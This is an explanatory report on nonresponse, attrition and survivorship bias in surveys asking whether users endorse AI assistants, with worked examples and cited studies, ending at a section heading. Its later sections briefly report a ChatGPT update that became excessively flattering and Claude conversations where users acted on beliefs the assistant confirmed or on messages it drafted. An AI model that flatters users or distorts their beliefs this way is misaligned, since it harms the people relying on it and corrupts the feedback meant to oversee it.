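# Nonresponse, attrition and survivorship bias in surveys of whether users endorse an AI assistant

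## What an endorsement survey measures and who can be missing from it

An endorsement survey asks people who have used a product whether, looking back, they are satisfied with their use of it, endorse it or regret it. Such surveys are useful to makers of AI assistants because clicks and hours of use do not show whether people approve of how they spent that time. But only some of the people who ever used the assistant answer the survey, and those who don't may hold different views.

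In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic invited users of its assistant, Claude, to a short interview that Claude itself conducted. Within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked what they most wanted AI to do for them and whether it had ever taken a step towards that, and 81% said yes, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The question concerned AI in general, and a person can truthfully say yes to it while regretting much else. The figure is therefore not quite a measure of whether people endorse relying on Claude, though it is close to a finding that four in five users are glad they have it. Anthropic cautioned that the respondents were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. Someone who opened an account in the spring, got bad advice and gave up by the summer had little chance of being included.

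### The starting cohort and the two endorsement rates

"Users" can mean everyone who holds an account, everyone who opened the product this month, or everyone who ever tried it. To judge how the product has served the people who took it up, the right group is the starting cohort, meaning everyone who began using it in a given period, including those who later left. The true endorsement rate is the share of that cohort who would say they endorse their use if all of them answered. The observed endorsement rate is the share of respondents who say so.

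Companies can compute only the observed rate. In *From customer survey feedback to software improvements*, Bertram, Hollender and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at SAP, describe how a large software firm might run its surveys and define a product satisfaction score as the percentage of participants who tick "satisfied" or "very satisfied". The score excludes customers who left before the survey and those who closed the survey window without answering.

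It is reasonable to ask whether current customers are content, and a firm worried about contract renewals may care about little else. But it is a mistake to apply a figure for the customers who remain to everyone who started.

### Staying, being invited and answering

A member of the starting cohort appears in the survey's results only if the company can still reach them and invites them, and they answer.

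Surveys usually reach only people who still use the product. Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019), drawing on their work at LinkedIn, explained in *Scalable Online Survey Framework* that a survey inside a product can sample only the people who use it while the survey is running. Anthropic recruited people for its interview in a similar way, through a pop-up in Claude.ai and a link for readers of the announcement, both open for one week (*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, 2025). An e-mail can reach people who have left if the company still has a working address for them.

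Invitation rules also exclude some current users. Anthropic offered the interview to people on its Free, Pro and Max plans who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. The interview tool was still running after March 2026, and Anthropic says it does not cover the company's commercial products, so people who use Claude only through an employer's account are not invited.

When OpenAI surveyed users of a ChatGPT voice feature in November 2024, it could show the questionnaire only on the web version, although it had first offered the feature only on mobile devices (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). People who talked to ChatGPT on a phone and never opened the website could not take part. In other surveys, the customer can control who is invited. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows users the question "How is Claude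 doing this session?", and customers can switch it off or set the probability that it appears, according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page. If an employer blocks nonessential network traffic, the question is off by default for its whole staff.

Answering these surveys is almost always voluntary. Phang and colleagues collected 4,076 responses to an eleven-question survey and warned of selection bias because users chose whether to fill it in. One question asked whether people felt they could rely on ChatGPT for useful or knowledge-seeking tasks. When users must find a feedback button themselves, many may never see it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products that collect feedback on their AI features and found feedback tools that were hard to discover and unclearly worded.

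A published response rate describes only the last of these filters. Anthropic also lets business customers survey their own staff about Claude, through a card that each person sees once and can dismiss. According to Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization*, administrators see how many surveys were shown, how many responses came back and the response rate. An employee who gave up on Claude before the card appeared is not counted, even if the response rate is 100%.

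### The inclusion probability

The chance that a given starter ends up in the result is the inclusion probability, p. It is the product of the three chances, each one conditional on having passed the filter before:

p = P(still reachable) × P(invited, if reachable) × P(answers, if invited)

Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant, and 600 of them would endorse their use if everyone answered. The true endorsement rate is 60%. Suppose also that 80% of the endorsers are still around when the survey runs but only 40% of the others, that the company invites half of those remaining at random, and that 10% of invited endorsers answer against 5% of the others. (The numbers are invented, and chosen to come out whole.)

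| | Would endorse | Would not endorse | Total | Share endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Still reachable | 480 | 160 | 640 | 75% |
| Invited | 240 | 80 | 320 | 75% |
| Answered | 24 | 4 | 28 | 86% |

The observed endorsement rate is 86%, even though all respondents answered truthfully and nobody's experience improved. Endorsers had a 4% chance of being included (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1), while everyone else had a 1% chance (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05). The odds of endorsement are therefore 1.5 to 1 in the cohort but 6 to 1 among the respondents, and the fourfold difference in inclusion accounts for the whole distortion.

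The random invitation excluded half the people but didn't bias the percentage, because people in both groups were equally likely to be excluded. A small p makes the estimate less precise, but bias arises only when p differs between people who would give different answers. For the answering step alone, the size of the bias depends on how many people don't reply and how far their views differ from those of the people who do.

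A bigger survey would not remove this bias. With a million starters and the same chances, 28,000 people would answer. The estimate would be 86%, with the usual margin of sampling error under half a percentage point, but the true rate would still be 60%. A set of 80,508 interviews can be biased in the same way.

The error can also make endorsement look lower than it is. Some people leave an assistant because they needed it for only one job and it did that job. Suppose the staying rates in the example were reversed, so that 40% of endorsers and 80% of the others remained, and everyone invited had the same 10% chance of answering. The survey would again collect 28 replies, but only 12 of them, or 43%, would be endorsements. Angry people may also be more likely to reply than contented ones. Duan and colleagues expected this of members who disliked a redesign when they were surveyed about it.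 A company cannot tell from the number of replies which of these situations it is in.

### Missing people, false answers and changed opinions

This report is about people missing from surveys, but two other problems can also make an endorsement figure misleading, and they call for different remedies. Respondents may give an answer that does not match what they think, out of politeness, poor memory or a wish to look sensible. Or they may answer honestly in March and hold the opposite view in September. In the worked example all 28 respondents told the truth, so better-worded questions would have left the figure at 86%. Finding everyone who left would not correct the answers of respondents who flatter the interviewer.

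In practice, selection bias and unreliable self-report can be hard to tell apart. When Anthropic first tried its interviewing tool, on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdwork platforms, 65% of the general sample said AI's main role in their work was collaborating with them rather than doing tasks for them. In the company's records of actual Claude conversations, the figures were 47% collaboration and 49% automation. Anthropic offered several possible explanations, including that the two groups contained different people and that people describe their own habits inaccurately. Either could account for the gap. Anthropic lists selection bias and unreliable self-report as separate limitations, and adds that a single snapshot cannot track how early enthusiasm changes with longer use.

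Users' opinions also change, so a true endorsement rate applies only to a particular time. Among users who started in January, the share who would endorse their use after one week can differ from the share who would endorse it after a year, and a survey can miss different people at each point.

### Why the question comes late

Asking people to look back on their use of an assistant is slower and more expensive than reading the logs, but developers need to do it because behaviour often doesn't show whether users approve. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied Google programmers using a coding assistant and found that conversations ran to about ten turns when the programmer sounded frustrated, compared with about six when they sounded happy and four when they sounded neutral. A product team that treated long conversations as a sign of success would have counted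 many frustrated ones as successes. Phang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT very heavily also reported more signs of dependence.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) accepts much of this. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are better evidence than time spent, but people can return out of habit, and someone who needed help with a single tax form has no reason to come back.

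People like being agreed with, which can skew the ratings they give on the spot. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. According to Frik and colleagues, the company said one contributing cause was a new training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

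Regret can take time to develop. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, found users who had sent people close to them messages that an assistant had drafted, and who later felt the words were not their own. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." They would probably have given the drafts a thumbs up at the time. Other users had acted on false beliefs that the assistant had confirmed, in some cases by ending relationships or moving house, and most of them expressed continued belief and no regret. The paper also notes that people may feel regret without telling the assistant, or may recognize what happened only years later.

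A survey meant to detect regret has to be delayed, and some users quit during the delay. If a tenth of the remaining users quit each month, 90 of every 100 are left after one month and about 53 after six. This would matter less if users quit at random, but Nam and colleagues found weak evidence that they don't. Programmers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the tool at all in the next. The correlation was only 0.15, and the researchers did not claim that frustration caused people to stop using the tool. Still, it suggests that the people most likely to have a complaint are somewhat less likely to be using the assistant when the survey is sent.

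Asking users sooner avoids the losses but changes what the survey measures. Bertram and colleagues note that a form inside the product captures an impression during use, not a judgement in retrospect. The Claude Code prompt is an example, since it asks about the session in progress. Anthropic calls it a simple product satisfaction metric.

### How little feedback there is

Even among people who stay, very few interactions get an explicit rating. The Google study covered Cider Chat, an assistant inside the company's internal programming environment, for nine weeks from March to May 2025. The 372 sampled programmers held about 6,300 conversations with some 36,000 turns, and every reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The programmers rated about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). Nam and colleagues attribute this to programmers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.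 LinkedIn's older in-product survey also had a response rate of about 0.6%, but as a share of people rather than turns.

The difference matters because a share of turns doesn't show how many people gave ratings. Each conversation belonged to one programmer, so at most about 120 of the 372 programmers could have rated anything, and a few habitual raters could have given all the ratings.

Nam and colleagues wanted a signal that did not depend on anyone pressing a button, so they had a language model judge the mood of programmers' follow-up messages. The model found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, overwhelmingly negative, and its labels matched those of human readers about three-quarters of the time. This method doesn't depend on users choosing to give feedback, but it still misses people who have stopped typing. Annoyance at one reply also differs from regret at having used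 the tool.

To keep out people who were merely trying the assistant, the researchers had already limited the sample to those who made more than ten requests in the nine weeks, a threshold based on the median level of use. That was reasonable for a study of substantial conversations, but it means that 0.6% is the rate among fairly committed users. A programmer who tried the assistant twice, disliked it and never went back is missing from both the 36,000 turns and the 200 ratings.

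## Nonresponse: who answers and who stays silent

Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who were invited but didn't answer. It belongs to the last of the three filters, so the comparison is between respondents and everyone who received the invitation. A contented user may ignore the question because nothing is wrong, and an unhappy one may ignore it because they have given up on the product. The observed endorsement rate will be too high if unhappy users ignore the question more often than contented ones, and too low if the reverse is true.

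### The covariance identity

Survey statisticians have a short formula for this bias. Suppose a company invites N people. Let yᵢ equal 1 if person i would endorse their use of the product and 0 if they would not, and let rᵢ be the chance that person i answers. The company wants the average of y over all N people, but it sees only the average over those who reply. Person i is among them with probability rᵢ, so in a large survey

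observed rate ≈ (sum of rᵢyᵢ) / (sum of rᵢ) = mean(ry) / mean(r)

The bias is this figure minus the rate the company wants, mean(y). Putting both terms over mean(r) gives

bias ≈ [mean(ry) − mean(r) × mean(y)] / mean(r) = Cov(r, y) / mean(r)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of r and y. It is positive if endorsers are more likely to answer than other people, negative if they are less likely, and zero if they are equally likely.

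Suppose a company invites 10,000 people to take a survey, and 6,000 of them would endorse their use. If 3% of the endorsers and 1% of the others answer, the company receives 180 endorsements and 40 other answers, so it reports 82% endorsement when the true figure is 60%. In the formula, mean(ry) is 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018, and mean(r) is 0.018 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.022. The covariance is 0.018 − 0.022 × 0.6 = 0.0048. Dividing by 0.022 gives a bias of 0.218, or 22 percentage points.

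If the two response rates are reversed, the covariance becomes −0.0048 and mean(r) falls to 0.018. The bias is then −27 points, and the company reports 33%.

| Endorsers' chance of answering | Others' chance of answering | Endorsements | Other answers | Response rate | Observed endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 180 | 40 | 2.2% | 82% |
| 1% | 3% | 60 | 120 | 1.8% | 33% |
| 2% | 2% | 120 | 80 | 2.0% | 60% |
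| 90% | 30% | 5,400 | 1,200 | 66% | 82% |

The first three surveys have nearly the same response rate, although their results run from 33% to 82%.

### Response rates and accuracy

In the last row of the table, two-thirds of the invited people answer, which would be a very high response rate for a survey inside a software product. The bias is the same as when 2.2% answer, because endorsers are still three times as likely to answer as everyone else.

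People who run surveys tend to treat a low response rate as a sign of bias. Duan and colleagues cite average response rates of 4.4% for postal surveys and 0.75% for online surveys. They write that respondents and nonrespondents tend to differ more in online surveys because fewer people answer them.

Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, collected 59 studies designed to estimate nonresponse bias, for instance by using information that existed for everyone in the sample. They found that the response rate was a poor guide to the size of the bias. Much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey, where the response rate hardly changes.

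The formula shows how that can happen. A person's chance of answering a survey may be closely related to one of their answers and unrelated to another. The people who answer a pop-up about an AI assistant might match the user population in age but still include too many enthusiasts. Endorsement is particularly hard to measure this way because a person's opinion of the product is also likely to affect whether they answer.

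*Issues Facing the Field* (2008), a statement by survey methodologists including Peytcheva, also called nonresponse rates poor indicators of nonresponse error. It added that the profession and the public had nonetheless learned to treat response rates as a mark of quality.

A high response rate limits how wrong the result can be, because the bias equals the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the gap in endorsement between respondents and nonrespondents. If 80% of people answer, and 70% of them endorse the product compared with 20% of nonrespondents, the bias is 0.2 × 50, or 10 points. If only 5% answer but the gap is 2 points, the bias is 1.9 points. The second survey is more accurate, but the company running it can't tell that from the replies, because the 95% who didn't answer could hold almost any view.

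Raising the response rate can make the estimate worse. Suppose 1% of endorsers and 1% of other users answer, which gives the correct figure of 60%. The company then rewrites its invitation in a way that appeals only to people who like the product, and the response rate among endorsers triples. The overall response rate rises from 1% to 2.2%, and observed endorsement rises to 82%.

### Evidence that satisfied people answer more

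A study of customer-service chats comes fairly close to the case of an AI assistant, though the agents were human. Park, Cha and Rhim (2018), in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, analysed about 167,000 text conversations from one year of Samsung's support service, mostly with customers in the United States. At the end of a typical chat, the agent thanked the customer and asked them to rate it on a five-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". Only 16.2% did so, and 20.3% of those chose one of the two lowest ratings.

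To estimate what the silent 83.8% thought, the researchers trained a neural network on the rated chats. It used the words and the pauses between messages to recognize chats that had received one of the two lowest ratings. It classed 54.5% of the unrated chats as dissatisfying. If that is right, about 49% of all the chats left the customer dissatisfied, more than twice the share in the survey.

The 54.5% is a model's estimate that no customer confirmed. On chats with known ratings, the network's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about one in five customers who were not dissatisfied. At that error rate, it would have put dissatisfaction among the raters at about a third, when the true figure was a fifth. Such errors alone would not explain a figure as high as 54.5%, but the network may have been less accurate on the unrated chats. Three people read 100 of those chats and judged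 whether each customer was dissatisfied. The network's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.296, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The readers agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.508. The study is reasonable evidence that customers who left no rating were less happy than those who did, but its estimate of the size of the difference is weakly supported.

Some of these customers may never have reached the question. Park and colleagues suggest that extremely dissatisfied people may have left the chat. A company that asks for a rating at the end of a conversation will miss anyone who leaves partway through, and may record them as having declined to answer.

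On eBay, too, buyers often stayed silent after a bad purchase. They could rate a seller after each transaction, and nearly all the ratings they left were positive. The usual score, positive ratings as a share of all ratings, therefore did little to separate good sellers from bad ones. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed a measure called effective percent positive, which divides a seller's positive ratings by the number of all their transactions. If two sellers each make 100 sales and receive no negative ratings, but one has 80 positive ratings and the other has 40, both score 100% on the usual measure, but they score 80% and 40% on the new one. Buyers who had dealt with low scorers on the new measure were less likely to come back to eBay, which is some evidence that silence can indicate a bad experience.

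The maker of an AI assistant could similarly divide endorsements by invitations. For the first row of the table above, that would give 180 out of 10,000, or 1.8%. This doesn't estimate how many people endorse the product, because it counts everyone who was too busy to answer as not endorsing it. It might still help compare two versions of the assistant, provided that contented users were equally likely to answer whichever version they used. On eBay the researchers could check the measure against whether buyers returned. That check is less useful for an assistant, because satisfied users may also leave.

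Researchers at Google have found that satisfied users respond more to surveys of its products as well.

### Evidence that strong or negative feelings bring answers

Review sites show a different pattern. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compiled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms the majority of reviews were very positive, some were negative and few were in between. The strength of this pattern depended on how selective customers were about what they reviewed. People with middling experiences seem to keep quiet, though such experiences may also be less common than one might think.

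*What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) reports an experiment that helps to decide between these explanations. A large European travel site, where customers could rate their hotel from 1 to 6, normally e-mailed them a review request the day after their trip. For 189,842 bookings in the summer of 2017, the site sent the first request one, two, five or nine days after the trip, choosing the delay at random. On the first day after the trip, a quarter of the customers had therefore received a request, while the rest had not but were otherwise alike.

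The researchers counted ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 6 as extreme. Among reviews written on the first day, 61% were extreme in the groups still waiting for the e-mail, and 55% in the group that had received it. They argue that people with moderate experiences are quicker to forget or neglect to write a review, and that the e-mail prompts some of them to write one. They also checked the text of the reviews and found no sign that the e-mail had made people describe their stays in milder terms. The published version of the paper, *Extremity Bias in Online Reviews*, adds evidence for an older explanation, that people get more out of sharing an extreme experience than a moderate one.

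In most comparisons the average rating hardly changed, because there were fewer extreme ratings at both ends. But an endorsement rate is a share, which can change even when the average does not. The first-day figures imply that if the site had defined satisfaction as a rating of 4 or more, it would have reported about 85% without the e-mail and 90% with it, although the share of top ratings fell slightly, from about 46% to 45%. The reviews people volunteered gave the worse picture of the hotels. Even with the e-mails, customers reviewed only 18.6% of bookings, so the experiment cannot show what the average guest thought.

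Bayerl et al. (2025), in *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, found that people prone to writing negative reviews are more likely to write them at weekends. Review requests that companies send at weekends also bring in more negative reviews than those sent on weekdays.

People are also selective about which of their experiences they rate. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, studied users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, in 2006. Listeners could rate any song as it played. The researchers asked volunteers to rate ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000, and compared these ratings with those the same people had previously chosen to give. Among the 5,400 participants with at least ten earlier ratings, scores of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs than for the self-chosen ones.

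About 65% of listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", and 78% said the same about songs they hated, but only 37% did about songs that left them neutral. About 1,700 ratings appeared in both sets for the same person and song, and these mostly agreed, so the difference between the sets came from which songs had ratings, not from people changing their minds. The decision to rate did not explain all of this difference, because users could also steer the station towards music they liked, and they seldom heard songs they would have hated.

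Users of an AI assistant choose which conversations to rate with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Someone who uses the assistant forty times in a month and rates two conversations has probably picked two that stood out. The share of thumbs up may therefore be a poor summary of that person's month, even if every user rates something.

In business software, a study at Cisco assumed that dissatisfied customers are more likely to answer, the opposite of what Google found.

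### Comparisons between groups

Product teams often care less about the exact level of endorsement than about whether one group is happier than another. Nonresponse distorts this comparison when it shifts the groups' scores by different amounts. Heffetz and Rabin, in *Conclusions regarding cross-group differences in happiness depend on difficulty of reaching respondents*, found an example in the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers, which recorded how many calls it took to get each person to take part. Women were happier than men among people who were easy to reach, but men were happier among those who were hard to reach. Interviewers who give up after a few calls could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from interviewers who persist.

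Factual questions have the same problem. *Difficulty to Reach Respondents and Nonresponse Bias* (Heffetz and Reeves, 2016) examined three large American government surveys that supply official figures on subjects such as unemployment, obesity and household spending, and found that people who responded readily gave different answers from people who needed many calls or visits. Both studies cover only people who eventually took part, and those who never did may be different again.

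Suppose a company surveys its paying users and its free users, and 60% of each group would endorse the assistant. If paying users reply at the rates in the first row of the earlier table and free users at the rates in the second, the survey will show 82% endorsement among paying users and 33% among free users. The company might conclude that the paid version is far better, even though the two groups differ only in who replies.

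### What could decide the direction for an AI assistant

The evidence from shops, hotels and radio suggests what to look for in surveys about AI assistants, but it does not establish the direction of the bias in those surveys.

The more effort an answer takes, the stronger a person's feelings must be before they will give one. Brandes and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people were more inclined to share extreme opinions when rating cost them something than when it was free. They also describe an Airbnb experiment in which offering a $25 coupon for a review made the reviews less extreme. A one-tap question should therefore attract more people with mild opinions than a twenty-minute interview. But the Google programmers seldom gave a rating even when it took one click, so the effort has to be judged against what the person is doing at the time.

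Anger can make users more or less likely to respond. It gives them a reason to complain, but it also makes them close the window, as some of Samsung's customers may have done. An angry user is probably more likely to press a thumbs-down button beside a bad answer than to reply to an e-mailed survey three weeks later.

Gratitude should make satisfied people more likely to respond, though it may be weaker towards software. A Samsung customer who gave five stars was also doing a favour for the person who had just helped them. In online markets, people sometimes rate each other kindly in the hope of being rated kindly in return, and *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026) lists this reciprocity among five key sources of bias. An AI assistant does not rate its users, so this motive is absent. But many people are polite to chatbots, and only measurement can show how often that politeness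 extends to filling in a survey.

Some people answer surveys out of habit, which biases the results if the habit is related to their opinion of the product. People who use an assistant every day have more chances to see the question, and they are likely to think better of the assistant than occasional users do. Response habits also differ between countries. Samsung's customers in India, Canada and the United Kingdom rated only 1% to 3% of their chats, a far smaller share than Americans did, yet their satisfaction scores were similar. A worldwide endorsement rate could therefore change because the mix of countries among the respondents changed.

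Finally, people may complain because they hope someone will fix the problem. This could be why LinkedIn's researchers expected members who disliked a redesign to be more likely to answer a survey about it, since a company can reverse a redesign. A subscriber who plans to stay has a similar reason to report a fault. Someone who followed an assistant's bad advice about a job or a marriage has much less to gain from saying so in a survey, because an answer will not undo the decision. Endorsement surveys may therefore miss serious regrets even when they collect many complaints about slow replies and lost files.

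These motives can combine differently in each channel, such as a pop-up, an e-mail or a feedback button, so the same users might look delighted in one and miserable in another. To find out whether a channel's scores are too high or too low, a company needs answers from some of the people who ignored it. It could draw a random sample of them and follow up with reminders, phone calls or payment until most had replied. If the people who had ignored the pop-up were less happy than those who answered it, the company would know that its pop-up scores were too high. It would still have to do the same for its e-mail survey, where the scores could be too low.

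## Attrition and survivorship: users who leave before they are asked

Phoning nonrespondents or offering them payment can bring in people who ignored a pop-up survey, but it will not reach people who quit using the assistant before the pop-up appeared, because they were never invited.

### Churn, attrition and survivorship bias

Users churn when they stop using a product. Attrition is the loss of people from a group that a researcher meant to follow over time. Churn and attrition often happen together, but either can happen alone. Someone who cancels a subscription in March may still answer the researcher's e-mail in April, and someone who uses the assistant every day may ignore it.

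Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by those who remain in it. A company can make this error with a single survey of current users, even if it doesn't track anyone over time.

A team led by Mark Egan of Harvard Business School analysed the card payments of 174 million consumers and found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers over a year (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Someone who stops paying may keep using a free version, so these figures overstate how many people leave altogether. Still, a survey of people who have subscribed for at least a year would miss more than half of those who signed up when they did.

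Many people who try a companion app, which offers an AI character as a friend or partner, don't use it much. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of American adults had tried one, including 10% who had used one only once and 8% who called themselves frequent users. Frequent users were about a quarter of those who had tried one. Surveys often sample only frequent or recent users. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions. Kaye's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* reports on 1,000 Americans who had used a chatbot in the previous week, in a sample matched to the census. Matching can make a sample resemble the country in age or income, but the sample still excludes people who gave up chatbots a month earlier.

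Usage figures can mislead in the same way. *How People Use ChatGPT*, an OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), grouped users by when they had signed up and found that daily messages per weekly active user had grown in every group. The researchers attribute the growth to better models and users' gradual discovery of new uses, but departures can also raise an average. If five people send one message a day and five send nine, the average is five. Once the five light users quit, the average is nine, although nobody is sending more. Departures can't be the whole explanation for ChatGPT, because total messages from its earliest users had also reached a record by 2025, and people who leave can only lower a total.

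### How the share of contented users rises

Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant in the same month. 600 are content with it and 400 are not. Each month 95% of the contented users stay, and 80% of the others. (These numbers are invented.)

| Months since starting | Content | Not content | Still using it | Share content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 1 | 570 | 320 | 890 | 64% |
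| 3 | 514 | 205 | 719 | 72% |
| 6 | 441 | 105 | 546 | 81% |

After six months 81% of the remaining users are content, though nobody changed their mind and the assistant stayed the same. After a year about 350 people remain, and 92% of them are content. Losing 65% of users in a year is plausible, since it falls within the range Egan's team found for subscribers. A real company would not know the gap between the two staying rates.

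The odds that a remaining user is content start at 1.5 to 1 and grow each month by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or 1.1875:

odds after t months = 1.5 × 1.1875ᵗ

As with response rates, only the ratio between the two groups' retention rates matters. If 76% of content users and 64% of the others stayed each month, 143 people would be left after six months, but 81% of them would again be content.

The monthly churn rate also falls, from 11% in the first month to 8% in the sixth, because most of the users likely to leave have already left. A manager who saw satisfaction rising and churn falling could easily take both as signs that the product was getting better.

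Companies usually survey all their current users at once, regardless of when they joined. If 1,000 people like these sign up every month for several years, the user base settles at about 12,000 contented users and 2,000 discontented ones, so 86% are content. If sign-ups then stop for six months, the share rises to 94%, because discontented users leave faster and no new ones replace them. An endorsement rate can therefore rise because a company has stopped attracting new users.

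A researcher could avoid survivorship bias by picking 1,000 new users and e-mailing them every month, whether or not they still used the assistant. Attrition could then bias the results just as much. If discontented people stopped answering at the rates in the example, the researcher would also find that 81% of respondents were content after six months.

### Apple's study of an assistant

In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2023) presented evidence that poor replies keep people away. They studied an older kind of smartphone assistant, which people spoke to for tasks such as checking the weather or starting navigation. They took a random sample of about 14,000 people who had used it during two weeks in August 2021 and picked one exchange per person. Human reviewers judged about 80% of the replies helpful.

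The researchers then compared how soon people came back after helpful and unhelpful replies. They adjusted for the device, the subject and wording of the request, the time of day and how active the person had been beforehand. At every point in the next two weeks, people who got an unhelpful reply were less likely to have returned. The gap was widest after about 24 hours, at 3.2 percentage points. It was consistently significant only from 8 to 65 hours after the exchange, and was not significant after about a week. People who got an unhelpful reply also used the assistant on fewer of the next three days. They used it on fewer of the next 14 days too, but that difference was not always significant.

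Xiu and colleagues treat this as a causal effect. Because unhelpful replies were not assigned at random, that requires adjusting for everything that affects both whether a reply is unhelpful and whether the user returns. A person with an odd, one-off question, for example, may be more likely to get a bad answer and also have less reason to come back the next day. Adjusting for the subject and wording should remove some of this bias, but perhaps not all. The result also shows people staying away for a few days rather than quitting. Even so, a survey of everyone who uses the assistant on a given Tuesday would slightly underrepresent people who got unhelpful replies on Monday.

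To study quitting, the researchers sampled 5,000 users from the six months after a product launch in late 2021. They classed about 17% as new because those users had not used the assistant in the first 60 days. The researchers scored each request for perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the words. A question about the weather scored 3.3, while one about the UV index scored 11.8. In the first month, new users' requests scored 30% higher than those of existing users, but the gap gradually disappeared.

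New users who were active for no more than 30 days made requests with an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who were active for more than three of the four follow-up months. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful reply to a high-perplexity request as to a low-perplexity one, so the people who dropped out had probably had worse experiences. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because people who quit early made all their requests while still exploring. The average for those who stayed probably includes later months, when new users in general asked simpler things.

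Xiu and colleagues conclude that some new users left and others adapted by learning what the assistant could handle. Users who stay may therefore be satisfied only with the narrower set of tasks they still give it. Someone who once wanted help planning a journey may now ask only for the temperature, get it every time and report being satisfied.

### From 60% to 68%

The Apple researchers also worked out how much this filter could distort a survey of active users. Let N be the number of people active in one period and s the share of users who are satisfied. A satisfied user returns in the next period with probability q, and a dissatisfied one with probability q − d. Another M people return after skipping the first period, and the model assumes that a share s of them are satisfied too. The active users in the next period are then

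satisfied: sqN + sM

dissatisfied: (1 − s)(q − d)N + (1 − s)M

Dividing the satisfied users by the total gives

observed share = s(qN + M) / [qN + M − (1 − s)dN]

If the number of active users holds steady, qN + M is roughly equal to N. N then cancels, which leaves

observed share ≈ s / [1 − (1 − s)d]

With s = 0.6 and d = 0.3, the observed share is 0.6/0.88, or 68%, when the true share is 60%.

That example assumes a gap of 30 points in the chance of returning, but the largest gap the researchers measured was 3.2 points. With that gap the formula gives 60.8%, an error that most companies could ignore. Small gaps matter more if they recur. If 95% of contented users and 91.8% of the others in the cohort of 1,000 stayed each month, the share of contented users would rise from 60% to 65% after six months and 69% after a year. Apple's data can't show whether that happens, because the measured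 effect followed a single reply and soon faded. Someone who gets ten bad replies in a row may react differently.

### Users who leave in the middle of a conversation

People also drop out within single conversations. To find out whether users were happy with ChatGPT's replies, Chatterji and colleagues had a language model read the user's next message in the same conversation, if there was one, and label the exchange good, bad or unknown. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

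Like the mood labels that Nam and colleagues used, this method misses anyone who stops typing after a useless answer. Suppose the model labels 300 exchanges good and 100 bad. If a quarter of the annoyed users start closing the window instead of complaining, the count becomes 300 to 75, and the ratio rises from three to four even though the answers are no better. Improved models may well explain the rise at OpenAI, but we can't rule out a change in who writes back from the ratio alone.

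Satisfied users can also go silent, since someone who gets the recipe they wanted has little reason to send another message. This may be one reason why results varied so much by subject. Good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one in chitchat, role play and personal reflection, where a satisfied user keeps talking. In technical help the ratio was 2.7 to one, perhaps because a satisfied user leaves once they have the code, though the answers may also have been worse.

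The sample left out conversations that users had deleted and all conversations from deactivated or banned accounts. So if someone disliked ChatGPT enough to close their account, the sample was missing the conversations that put them off.

Regret is even harder to find in transcripts, because it often comes after the conversation ends. *Who's in Charge?*, the study that found users regretting messages an assistant had drafted for them, covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers used a language model to look for signs, such as expressions of regret, that people had acted against their own values on the assistant's guidance. They found such signs in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500.

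The researchers think this is probably a lower bound. A person may act on advice, regret it and never return to the conversation to say so. The method also examined each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who complained in a new chat the next day.

Ratings don't fill this gap. Among conversations with user feedback, the researchers also flagged those in which Claude could have distorted a person's beliefs or values, or in which the person had handed over important personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. The flagged conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers say a change in who gives feedback is one possible explanation.

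### Satisfied leavers

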